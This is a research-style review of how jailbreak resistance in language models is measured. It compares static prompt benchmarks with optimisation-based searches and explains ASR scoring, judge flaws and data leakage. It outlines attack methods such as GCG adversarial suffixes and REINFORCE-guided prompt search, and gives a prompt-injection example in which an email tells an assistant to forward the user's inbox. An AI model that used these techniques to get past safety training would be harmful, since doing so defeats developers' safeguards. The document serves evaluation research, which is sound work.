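# Optimisation-based jailbreak search and static prompt benchmarks as measures of language model robustness

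## What does it mean to measure a model's resistance to jailbreaks?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on enormous quantities of text from the internet, which teaches it a good deal that they don't want it to share, such as how to run a fraud or make a weapon. They try to address this in a second round of training. People write example answers and compare pairs of the model's own answers, and the developers adjust the model towards the answers people prefer. The model learns, among other things, to politely refuse requests for help with crimes. The part of this second round that concerns harm is called safety training.

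A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Every major AI laboratory now publishes safety tests before it releases a model, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that regulators have begun to treat such tests as their main empirical basis for oversight. Testers measure resistance to jailbreaks in two ways. In a static benchmark, the tester sends the same prompts to every model and counts the harmful answers. In an optimisation-based search, a program proposes a prompt, scores the model's reply, and uses the score to propose a better prompt, until the model produces a harmful answer or the budget runs out. The two can give very different results for the same model because they calculate different things.

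### The model and the filters around it

Users of a commercial chatbot seldom interact with the trained model alone. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a common arrangement in which a separate, usually smaller model classifies the main model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. If it flags something, the user sees a stock refusal. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), lists other safeguards in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Developers can put standing instructions (the system prompt) ahead of every conversation, log what users do, and ban those who look malicious.

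The target model in a jailbreak test is whatever combination of these layers the tester chose to attack, so a score for "the model" may be a score for the model plus two filters. NIST warns that filters can themselves be attacked and that their failures may coincide with those of the model they monitor, so the layers may not protect independently.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection. Willison (2024) complained that people said "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. For Nasr and colleagues, a jailbreak is an attack by the user against the intent of the model's designer, whereas a prompt injection is an attack by a third party against the intent of the user. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) distinguishes them by who controls the input. The jailbreaker usually types it, whereas the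 indirect injector hides instructions in a web page, email or document that an AI agent will later read. For instance, someone might ask an assistant to summarise the day's email when one of the messages contains an order to forward the inbox to a stranger.

The boundary between jailbreaks and prompt injections is not always clear. NIST also uses "direct prompt injection" for a user whose own text overrides the system prompt. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection methods, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target (getting past the model's safety training) and an injection by its mechanism (overriding an instruction the system should trust), so a single input can be both. Reserving "prompt injection" for instructions hidden in material the model reads avoids most of this overlap. The distinction matters for measurement because an injection test can often check whether the assistant followed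 the planted instruction, while a jailbreak test requires judging whether a piece of writing is harmful.

### The parts of a test

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, analyse jailbreak tests as a social scientist might analyse an intelligence test. The tester starts with a list of behaviours, each a harmful request that an attacker might want the model to fulfil. An attack turns each request into one or more prompts. The target model replies under particular settings, including how much randomness goes into its choice of words. A judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another language model, decides whether each reply is harmful. Finally, the tester combines the verdicts into a score, nearly always the attack success rate (ASR).

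Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the term "attack success rate" is misleading. It suggests the share of attacks that succeed, but researchers usually report the share of behaviours for which the attack succeeded, and they differ in how many tries they allow for each behaviour. Researchers also use a judge to decide which replies are harmful, often without writing down the definition of harm it is meant to apply. A tester could define an unsafe reply as one containing the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly, but the result would be useless as a measure of harm.

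### Two quantities

Let x₁, …, x_N be the behaviours and M the target model. Let J be the judge's verdict on a reply, 1 for harmful and 0 for anything else. Where the judge gives a score between 0 and 1 instead, the tester can set a cut-off; *JailBound* (2026) counts a success at 0.5 or above. A static test has one fixed prompt pᵢ for each behaviour, and its score is the plain average of the verdicts:

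Static ASR = (1/N) × Σᵢ J(xᵢ, M(pᵢ))

A search-based test may try up to B prompts for each behaviour, written pᵢ₁ to pᵢ_B, and keeps the best verdict it finds (best for the attacker, that is) before averaging:

Search ASR(B) = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxₖ J(xᵢ, M(pᵢₖ)), where k runs from 1 to B

The only change is the "max". The idea is older than chatbots. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula of the same form for image classifiers that averages, across images, the worst error any permitted alteration of the image can cause.

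This invented example shows how much the "max" can affect the result. It uses five behaviours, four wordings of each request, and the following verdicts from the judge.

| Behaviour | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Best verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
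| Average | 20% | 20% | 40% | 0% | 60% |

A static benchmark that used wording 1 would give an ASR of 20%, while a search that tried all four wordings would give 60%. The model is the same in both cases, and only four of its twenty replies (20%) were harmful. The search score also rises with the budget, from 20% at B = 1 to 40% at B = 2 and 60% at B = 3, then stays at 60% at B = 4. A real search would write different candidates for each behaviour based on earlier replies, but the score would be calculated in the same way. A search is certain to score at least as high as a static test only if the static prompts are among those it tries and the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt.

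The table also contains a third number, which is easy to confuse with the second. Wording 3 alone succeeds on 40% of behaviours, the highest rate for any single wording. Some searches look for the one prompt that works most widely. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) search for the system prompt with the highest average harm score over a whole set of requests. Their result is a maximum of averages, which can never exceed the average of the maxima over the same candidate prompts (60% in the example). Both figures are valid, but comparing one model's 40% of the first kind with another's 60% of the second doesn't show which model is safer.

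The behaviours and model used in the search also matter. A tester can score an attack on the behaviours used to optimise it or on held-out behaviours. The tester can also optimise prompts on one model and try them on another, which is called transfer. *JailBound* defines its transfer rate as the ordinary ASR that prompts optimised on the first model achieve on the second.

### Average-case and worst-case failure

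A static ASR is an average-case measure that estimates how often a model fails on prompts of a certain kind. A few hundred representative prompts are enough for a tolerably good estimate. But people working in security usually want to know whether a determined person could make the system fail at all. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail, and will almost certainly be unable to distinguish it from a system that never fails. But an attacker does not draw inputs at random, and will steer towards the failing input if there is a way to do so.

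The search score combines the two questions by taking the worst case over wordings and the average over behaviours. That seems a reasonable compromise, though the score still depends on who chose the behaviours. Which question deserves priority depends on the harm. For rude replies to ordinary customers, the average is most of what a company needs to know. The worst case matters more for instructions that could help someone kill many people, because one malicious person with a reliable jailbreak may be enough to cause the harm, even if other people rarely find it.

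### Why a measured rate is a lower bound

When a search succeeds on a behaviour, someone can read the reply and confirm it, and the matter is settled: there is a prompt that makes this model do this thing. A failed search settles much less, because it leaves open every prompt that it did not try. Write V for the share of behaviours on which some prompt or other would work. The best of B prompts cannot beat the best of all possible prompts, so

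Search ASR(B) ≤ V

and the same holds for the static score. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, state the point plainly: the worst behaviour that testers find gives only a lower bound on the worst there is. Nobody can close the gap by trying everything, since there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read) than particles in the known universe.

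The evidence suggests that a given test can fall far below V. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks and ran them under one judge. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had an ASR of 0% against six of the attacks and 94% against the most successful, so a tester who had picked one of those six would have found a perfect score. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B looked stronger still, with an average ASR of about 9% and 15 attacks at zero, yet one attack reached 82%. The same prompt can also get different answers on different attempts, because models choose their words partly at random. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that a model that refuses a request once may still give a harmful answer when someone repeats it.

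The bound is guaranteed only if the judge is right whenever it calls a reply harmful. If the judge had misread a harmless reply to behaviour 4 in the table above, the true search score would be 40%, and the reported 60% might exceed V, violating the inequality. Such false positives are the main way a measured ASR can overstate a weakness. The bound also applies only to the behaviours on the list and the kind of access the attacker had.

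Researchers who accept that an attack success rate (ASR) gives only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability do not always word this carefully. Che and colleagues write at one point that some attacks can "over-estimate a model's robustness", where their reasoning requires an over-estimate of its vulnerability. The two are easy to confuse because a lower bound on vulnerability is an upper bound on robustness. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a single ASR as the maximum an attacker can achieve under one configuration of an attack, which would be true only if further attempts under the same settings added nothing. Its own experiments found that other settings exposed further vulnerable prompts. Shamsi and colleagues first say that static benchmarks "may underestimate" the risk, then that they "substantially underestimate" it, based on four models. The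 lower bound supports the first wording, but the second is a claim about the size of the gap, which has to be measured for each model.

### What a failed attack is worth

A clean result is evidence of robustness, but the evidence is weaker when the failures being tested for are rarer. Kaur calculates how much a clean result should shift a reasonable person's beliefs by comparing the hypothesis that a model fails on some proportion of prompts with the hypothesis that it fails on half that proportion. If the proportions are 1% and 0.5%, then 520 independent prompts without a failure cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14, which is strong evidence. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result cuts the odds by a factor of only about 1.3, which is hardly any evidence.

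The same calculation explains why a failed search can be stronger evidence of robustness than a failed list of prompts. If a procedure breaks 90% of weak models and only 10% of strong ones, one failure cuts the odds that the model is weak by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to match this if each prompt broke weak models 0.1% of the time and strong ones 0.05% of the time. A procedure that breaks weak and strong models equally often provides no evidence either way, however high its ASR. These numbers are illustrative, and Kaur treats the behaviour of adaptive testing on rare harms as an open question. Still, a sensible reading of the lower bound is that a failed attack is stronger evidence the more likely it was to succeed if the model had a weakness.

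Che and colleagues tried to estimate the true figure from above, using attacks stronger than any prompt. They took a small open model, used eight methods to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology, and attacked the resulting models both with prompts and by tampering with their internals. The method that did best overall lowered the model's score on a biology test from 0.70 to 0.26. The best prompt attack raised it only to 0.28, while tampering raised it to 0.66, which showed that the model still had knowledge the prompts had failed to recover. In their experiments, the success of tampering gave a cautious, rather high estimate of what unseen prompt attacks would achieve. This pattern is not guaranteed to hold elsewhere, and tampering requires a degree of control over the model that outsiders rarely have with a commercial one.

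### What the attacker can see

Testers classify attacks by how much of the target model the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. With black-box access, the attacker sends prompts and sees the output. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access into two cases, depending on whether the service returns the probabilities for each word along with the text, or only the text. NIST uses "grey-box" for access between white-box and black-box.

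Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence should be tested as if the attacker knew exactly how it works, an assumption cryptographers have made since the nineteenth century. A defence that survives a fully informed attacker should survive a less informed one, but not necessarily the other way round. For language models, access to the model's internals helps attackers less in practice than one might expect. Nasr and colleagues found that gradient-based attacks are still unreliable because text is discrete (a word can't be changed slightly, as a shade of grey can), and they generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. Access to the internals still matters for models whose weights anyone can download, and prompts found on those models sometimes work on closed ones.

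### Two meanings of "static" and two of "adaptive"

Researchers use the word "adaptive" in two senses, and much of the apparent disagreement between papers goes away once one knows which is meant. Shamsi and colleagues call an attack adaptive if it uses feedback, with a judge scoring the replies and an optimiser rewriting the prompt. For Carlini and colleagues and for Nasr and colleagues, an attack is adaptive if someone has designed or adjusted it to beat the particular defence under test. An off-the-shelf search program run with its default settings against a new defence is adaptive only in the first sense, and Nasr and colleagues count such evaluations among the flawed ones. An expert who reads how a defence works and writes a single prompt to exploit it has made an adaptive attack in the second sense, without any automated loop. It is clearer to call the feedback loop a search and keep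 "adaptive" for attacks tailored to a defence.

"Static" also covers two kinds of test. Some use a fixed set of plain harmful requests and measure whether the model refuses when asked outright. Others use old jailbreaks that researchers collected because they had worked on an earlier model. A low score on the second kind sounds more impressive, but Nasr and colleagues warn that many defences are designed using known attacks, for example as training examples, so a good result on a similar set may show little more than that the defence has learned those examples.

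## What do fixed prompt benchmarks contain, and what can they show?

Researchers keep returning to a few lists of harmful requests from 2023 and 2024, and newer benchmarks still borrow from them.

### The early sets

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) published AdvBench with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They had a model without safety training write 500 passages of harmful text and about 500 instructions that a safe model should refuse. An attack on a passage succeeds if the target model reproduces it exactly. An attack on an instruction succeeds if the model makes a real attempt to comply, which the researchers checked largely by looking for stock refusals such as "I'm sorry". The paper is mainly about a gradient-based search for text that makes a model comply when an attacker adds it to a request, and AdvBench supplied the goals for that search.

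Bhardwaj and Poria (2023) used ChatGPT to write the 1,960 questions in HarmfulQA, which cover ten topics. They built the set mainly to produce example conversations for safety training. That makes it less suitable as a test, because a developer may well have already used it to train the model.

HarmBench (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) was meant to make results from different laboratories comparable. It has 510 behaviours: 200 plain requests, 100 that come with a passage of context, 100 requests for copyrighted text and 110 that involve an image. For most behaviours, a language model judges whether a reply carries out the request. The researchers trained this judge on GPT-4's verdicts and checked it against human ones. They also fixed the length of the replies, because they had found that the attack success rate fell as replies got longer. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the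 judge caused this fall, since extra words at the end of a harmful reply rarely make it harmless.

JailbreakBench (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is smaller, with 100 behaviours in ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies. Just over half of the behaviours are original, and the rest come from earlier sets, including AdvBench and HarmBench. The benchmark also includes 100 harmless requests on the same topics, so that testers can catch a model that scores well by refusing everything. To choose a judge, the team compared several candidates with human verdicts on 300 replies.

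Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) complained in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that earlier sets contained vague or unanswerable questions, and that researchers gave attacks credit for useless replies. Their set has 313 questions, and their judge grades each reply on three points: whether the model refused (1 or 0), how specific the reply is (1 to 5) and how convincing it is (1 to 5). The score is

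StrongREJECT score = (1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

StrongREJECT scores a refusal 0 and a detailed, convincing answer 1. A reply that agrees to help but gets 2 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores 0.25. AdvBench's original rule, which only checks for refusals, would count the same reply as a full success, so a model can look much safer under StrongREJECT.

### Fixed behaviours, changing prompts

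The makers of these sets mostly intended them as targets for attacks, though later papers often call them static. The full title of HarmBench describes "A Standardized Evaluation Framework for Automated Red Teaming and Robust Refusal". Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks, one of which sends the request unchanged, against 33 models and defences. They also divided the behaviours into a validation set and a test set, so that researchers could tune attacks on the first and report results on the second. JailbreakBench is also built for attacks, with rules about what access an attacker may have and a public store of the prompts that successful attacks produced. Both benchmarks keep the behaviours fixed and let the prompts change.

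HarmBench is a static benchmark when testers send its behaviours unchanged or disguise them in the same way for every model. A HarmBench score therefore means little unless the reader knows which attack was used. In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on 200 HarmBench behaviours. Depending on the attack, the success rate ranged from 0% to 68.5% against OpenAI's o1-mini and from 1% to 79.5% against Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

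For this reason, descriptions of HarmBench in later work need checking. Xu and colleagues say that it contains 200 harmful objectives, but that is the size of its plain-request group alone. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, calls HarmBench "single-turn by design" and says that such benchmarks understate the risk from attackers who keep trying. The judge does score the reply to a single message, but several of the 18 attacks query the target model repeatedly while composing that message. HarmBench therefore understates the risk from persistent attackers mainly when testers leave those attacks out.

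### What has replaced or extended them

*TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese state-owned company China Telecom, pooled and filtered requests from AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and GuidedBench. It kept a request only if leading models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 consistently refused it when someone asked it outright. The request also had to state its harmful purpose directly, without a role-play story, and sound like something a malicious person might ask. The researchers tried to avoid harmless questions that had been made "harmful" by putting the word "illegally" in front. After removing near-duplicates, they had 342 requests in 12 categories, which they combined with 19 attacks and 19 judges.

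The refusal rule makes for cleaner tests of attacks, but if GPT-4 and Claude 3 already refuse every request on the list, sending the requests unchanged provides little information about any model that is at least as cautious. Nearly all the information then comes from the choice of attack. On the same 342 requests, one attack had an ASR of 2% against OpenAI's GPT-5 and another had an ASR of 61%.

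The categories also depend on whose rules the makers used. Chen and colleagues based theirs partly on Chinese law and a Chinese national standard, and their list includes "Political Risk". JailbreakBench's categories are based on an American company's policies. A low ASR shows that a model follows the rules behind the list, but people in another country may care about different rules.

Xu and colleagues' Security Cube framework keeps HarmBench's behaviours but measures more than the ASR. It also records how consistently an attack works when repeated, how well its prompts transfer between models, and how much text and time it uses. Two automated judges scored the replies, and people settled the cases where the judges disagreed.

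The benchmarks with the most institutional backing come from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium whose AI safety group includes Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and many universities. Its AILuminate benchmarks use 59,624 prompts across safety and security tests. The jailbreak benchmark starts with 1,200 public prompts in 12 categories, which MLCommons sends unchanged to see how a system responds to an ordinary user. MLCommons then applies a set of attacks and grades the replies by the same rules. It calls the difference between the two results the "Resilience Gap".

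MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports results for 39 systems without naming them. Three were graded "Very Good" on the plain prompts, but none was graded above "Good" under attack. The grade fell by one step for 29 systems and by two for six, and stayed the same for the other four. But the grades cover wide ranges. "Good" includes scores from 7.7% to 23.1%, where lower is safer, so a system could triple its score and keep its grade.

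The latest version, 0.7, dates from February 2026. It is a plan for choosing attacks and contains no new scores, and MLCommons (2026) states that it is not a benchmark release. In June 2026 the MLCommons website still listed version 0.5, marked as a draft, as the current jailbreak benchmark. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) argue that developers of earlier benchmarks chose attacks without stating why, so famous styles of jailbreak crowded out less visible ones. They propose sorting attacks by how they manipulate the model, assigning each prompt to exactly one category, and sampling across the categories. Failure rates for each category would then show which kinds of manipulation a system cannot handle.

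The proposal leaves out attacks that unfold over several messages and favours fixed, documented transformations over prompts that adapt to the target model. It is therefore a static benchmark containing both plain and disguised prompts, and it would support claims about known types of single-message attack.

### Why testers still use fixed lists

The most obvious reason to use a fixed list of prompts is that it takes less time and compute than a search. Xu and colleagues measured the tokens and time each attack used per behaviour against a small Llama model. An attack that only reformats the request took about 900 tokens and 15 seconds, while the most demanding search took about 444,000 tokens and 11 minutes. A plain request would take less than either, so a developer can run a fixed list on every new version of a model and save the searches for versions it means to release.

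Fixed prompts also give steadier results. Xu and colleagues tried each attack ten times on each of 12 questions and measured how much the outcomes varied, from 0 if an attack always succeeded or always failed to 0.5 if it succeeded half the time. The reformatting attack averaged 0.06, whereas a search in which one language model rewrites prompts for another averaged 0.31. Some searches are steady, and the most resource-intensive one averaged 0.03, but a tester who uses an unsteady search has to repeat it several times before concluding that a new model is more robust.

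A shared list also makes it harder for developers to choose only tests on which their models do well. For this reason, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran HarmBench and four other sets on 24 models in *HELM Safety*, a Stanford project. They cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and evaluators were using only 12 on the leading models in March 2024. Kaiyom and colleagues also point out that the UK's AI Safety Institute had published results for five models without naming them.

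Plain requests are a reasonable stand-in for ordinary misuse. Most people who want something harmful from a chatbot presumably start by asking for it, and many will give up after a refusal. If a model complies with a large share of clearly harmful plain requests, that is enough to show it is unsafe, without a jailbreak search. This depends on the requests being harmful, and some benchmarks include requests that aren't.

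### Requests that are not harmful

Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote for *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, ten for each of 16 kinds of content that the usage policies of large AI companies forbid. Chu and colleagues reported that the unmodified requests succeeded 31% of the time on the most resistant model, Llama 2 7B, and 52% on the least resistant, Vicuna 7B. In some categories the success rate was between 80% and 94%.

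Such numbers may reflect harmless requests rather than very unsafe models. The requests include one for tips on using adult dating apps and another for an explanation of how the subscription model of adult websites works. Answering these does not violate any sensible reading of the policies.

Chouldechova and colleagues then compared the ten requests in one category, "Political Activities", with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force when Chu and colleagues did their study. The policy forbade campaigning and lobbying, including campaign material aimed at particular demographic groups. Complying would clearly violate the policy for only one request. Seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless.

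Many of the requests begin with "Can you", so a model may reasonably read them as asking what it can do and answer yes. One mentions campaign materials without saying that the campaign is political, and Llama 3 took it to be about marketing. Llama 3 refused the only request that was a clear violation. Yet Chu and colleagues had reported that this category had the highest ASR, over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban.

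The audit covers one prompt set, and only one of its categories in detail, so it doesn't show that AdvBench or HarmBench has the same fault to the same degree. But it gives a simple check for any list. If a cautious model complies with a large share of the unmodified requests, someone should read those requests before drawing conclusions about the model.

Chouldechova and colleagues raise a related objection to comparing categories. Nobody calibrates the difficulty of the requests, so a list may contain an easy test on adult content and a hard one on hate speech. A higher failure rate in one category therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model is weaker there. Comparing two models within one category avoids this problem, provided the category's requests are sound.

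### Saturation

A test is saturated when the models being compared all score at or near the same end of the scale. This happens partly because small tests can miss rare failures. A model that fails on 3% of requests of a certain kind still has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 100 independent requests of that kind. JailbreakBench has only 100 behaviours, so it cannot reliably distinguish a model that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 3% of the time.

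Attacks saturate too, as the Security Cube results illustrate. One attack from 2024 had an ASR of at least 91% on six of the ten models and at most 5% on the other four. This divides the models into two groups but gives almost no information about the order within each. The attack had an ASR of exactly 0% on o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max. A different attack on the same behaviours did separate these three models, with ASRs of 68.5% on o1-mini, 27% on Gemini and 0% on Qwen.

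According to the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the non-profit research group FAR.AI built 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations of publicly known jailbreak techniques for each of four models. The group counted an attack as "universal" if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

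The test separates the two weak models from the two strong ones, but it cannot rank the strong ones. Zero successes in 1,000 random trials is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 0.3% for random combinations of these techniques. The result does not bound the success rate of techniques outside the collection. FAR.AI presents its accompanying safety standard as a minimum, and it seems right to treat zero successes on this test the same way.

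Some benchmarks of plain requests are not yet saturated. In MLCommons' version 0.5 results, none of the 39 systems earned the top grade, which requires a score of 0.1% or less, even before any attack. An average over 1,200 varied prompts leaves more room for improvement than a short list of prompts that the best models already refuse.

### Leakage into training data

Once a benchmark is public, developers may train on it, deliberately or by accident. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a company tests two versions of a system on the same benchmark, not knowing that its engineers included the benchmark in the second version's training data. The comparison is worthless even though the test procedure is the same for both versions.

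As a precaution, developers get no advance access to AILuminate's prompts or to the model that judges the replies, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). But the jailbreak benchmark takes its 1,200 starting prompts from AILuminate's public demonstration set, so developers could train on those.

Xu and colleagues suspected that newer models might do well on HarmBench because they had seen it. To measure how much this leakage matters, they wrote new harmful requests with as little overlap with HarmBench as possible and ran the same 13 attacks. They also trained two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, directly on HarmBench to see whether this would make them as resistant as the newer models. These are the average ASRs across the 13 attacks, calculated from their detailed results.

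| Models | HarmBench requests | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| Two older models, as released | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| The same two, after training on HarmBench | 32.1% | 32.6% |
| o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8% | 22.8% |

The newer models did slightly worse on the unfamiliar requests and the older ones slightly better, which narrowed the newer models' lead from about 40 percentage points to 36. Familiarity with HarmBench might therefore explain a tenth of the lead. Training on HarmBench cut the older models' ASR by almost as much on the new requests (26 points) as on HarmBench itself (28 points), so the models seem to have learned to refuse harmful requests in general rather than memorised the benchmark. In that case, a leaked list could make a model safer but its score less trustworthy.

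These figures may be unreliable for two reasons. Xu and colleagues class Qwen2.5 as older than HarmBench, but HarmBench came out in early 2024 and Qwen2.5 later that year, so its training data may have included HarmBench's prompts. More seriously, the 13 figures for the retrained Mistral on HarmBench are identical to the 13 for the retrained Qwen on the new requests. This is almost certainly a copying error, and it affects both averages in the table's middle row. The other half of the study, which compares the newer and older models, doesn't use those figures and is more reliable.

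Even that half tests only the leakage of behaviours. The attacks rewrote every request before the target model saw it, so the study cannot show how much a model's score on plain requests would improve if it had memorised them word for word. The study also does not cover known attacks leaking into the training of defences.

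## How does automated search find prompts that make a model fail?

Nasr and colleagues point out that most jailbreak search programs run the same loop. The program proposes candidate prompts, scores them on the target model, selects the most promising, and updates whatever it uses to produce the next batch. General prompt optimisers, such as those in the DSPy toolkit, work similarly. The jailbreak methods differ mainly in what they count as a good score and what they change in the update.

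### Three rounds with a forbidden flower

Suppose a developer has told a chatbot never to use the word "hibiscus", and a tester runs a search program to find a question that makes the chatbot use it. The program asks two questions per round, and a judge scores each reply from 0 (no progress) to 10 (the reply contains the word).

| Round | Question | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the forbidden word? | Refuses to answer | 0 |
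| 1 | What is Hawaii's state flower? | Describes the flower without naming it | 4 |
| 2 | What colour is Hawaii's state flower? | Yellow | 2 |
| 2 | What is the Hawaiian name of Hawaii's state flower? | Gives the Hawaiian name | 7 |
| 3 | How do you pronounce the Hawaiian name? | Explains the pronunciation | 5 |
| 3 | What is the Latin name of Hawaii's state flower? | *Hibiscus brackenridgei* | 10 |

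After round 1 the program keeps the question about Hawaii, because the reply at least described the flower. In round 2 it tries two variations, and the request for the Hawaiian name does better. In round 3 it builds on that request and succeeds. The search took six questions, and a static test made up of the two questions in round 1 would not have found the failure.

The search depends heavily on its score, which can give too little guidance or reward the wrong replies. Jailbreak searches have had both problems. If the judge had recorded only whether a reply contained the word, the first five replies would all have scored 0, and the program would have had no basis for choosing between questions. If the judge had rewarded any mention of a flower, the program might have settled on a question about roses.

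### Gradient-guided token search

The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in the 2023 paper that also introduced AdvBench. GCG adds a short string of tokens after a harmful request and optimises that string, leaving the request unchanged. The optimised string is usually gibberish. GCG needs white-box access because it uses the model's gradients.

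Its score is the probability that the model begins its reply with a particular opening, one that agrees to the request and repeats it. In symbols, the program tries to minimise the loss

L(p) = −log P(t | p)

where p is the whole prompt, including the added tokens, and t is the agreeing opening. If the probability of the opening rises from 1 in 10,000 to 60%, the loss falls from about 9.2 to 0.5.

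At each step, the program uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would reduce the loss most at each position in the string. It draws 512 single-token replacements from this shortlist, calculates the actual loss for each, and keeps the best. Trying every possible replacement instead would take 600,000 evaluations per step with 20 added tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000. The usual run of 500 steps still takes 500 × 512 = 256,000 evaluations for one behaviour, though each only calculates the loss and doesn't generate a full reply.

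Zou and colleagues searched for prompts that make a model begin its reply by agreeing, on the idea that it will then usually carry on and answer the request. They considered targeting a complete harmful answer but rejected this for two reasons. A request has many possible answers, and the model might be very unlikely to write the one the tester picked. A specific answer is also no use for finding one string that works on many requests. They made the opening repeat the request because a search that targeted only the first word could find a prompt that changes the subject, so that the model says "sure" to something harmless.

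On the open model Vicuna 7B, GCG produced harmful behaviour for 99 of 100 requests. It also reproduced 88 of 100 harmful passages exactly, against 25 for AutoPrompt, an earlier method that commits to one token position at each step, whereas GCG considers all of them. Strings optimised on open models also worked on commercial ones, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude. Zou and colleagues suggested that the strings may have transferred better to the GPT models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies. If so, a low transfer rate may only mean that the target is unlike the model used in the search.

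### From "starts by agreeing" to "judged harmful"

The probability that a model opens its reply by agreeing is only a proxy for a harmful reply, and sometimes a poor one. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025) describes a run against Google's Gemma 1.1 7B in which GCG made the agreeing opening more than 60% likely, but the model completed its reply harmlessly. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) calls such replies "pseudo-harmful". For example, a model may agree to write dangerous code and give the function an alarming name, but then write a safe version.

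Geisler and colleagues call this kind of objective inconsistent, because improving the score does not reliably make the attack stronger. Even a perfect optimiser could therefore finish with a very low loss and no jailbreak, and the tester might conclude that the model was robust when the fault was in the score.

They replaced the objective with the one the tester actually cares about. The program now looks for the prompt p that maximises

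E[J(x, M(p))]

where x is the behaviour, M(p) is the target model's reply, J is the judge's score for that reply (here any number between 0 and 1), and E is the average over the replies the model might give. If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities, this is simply the probability of a harmful reply.

The program can't calculate this average directly, so it estimates it with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. At each step it collects a few replies, has the judge score them, and changes the prompt so that replies with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. The old objective is a special case in which the program always uses the same agreeing opening and gives it the highest score.

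With the rest of the attack kept almost the same, GCG's success rate on 200 HarmBench behaviours rose from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B, from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B, and from 86% to 95% on Vicuna. Geisler and colleagues then attacked a version of Llama 3 with a defence called circuit breakers, and the success rate rose from 2% to 23%. Their abstract reports 50%, which isn't comparable with the 2% because it covers only the behaviours on which the attack had already succeeded against the undefended model, and the search started from the harmful replies found there.

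The gradients also mattered less than the objective used to score candidates. On Llama 3, a version that changed tokens at random and picked the best candidate with the new objective did much better than ordinary GCG, which uses gradients but picks candidates by how likely the model is to open its reply by agreeing.

The new objective has its own weaknesses. HarmBench's judge nearly always returned a score close to 0 or 1, the same problem as with the judge that only checks for "hibiscus". Geisler and colleagues eased this by also scoring the first parts of each reply. The same judge also guided the GCG search and counted its successes, so some of the gain might have come from replies that the judge wrongly counted as successes. They looked at random examples and saw no systematic problem. They also applied the new objective to a second gradient attack, using one judge for the search and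 another for the final count. Success rates still rose on all five models, though only from 17% to 22% on Llama 2.

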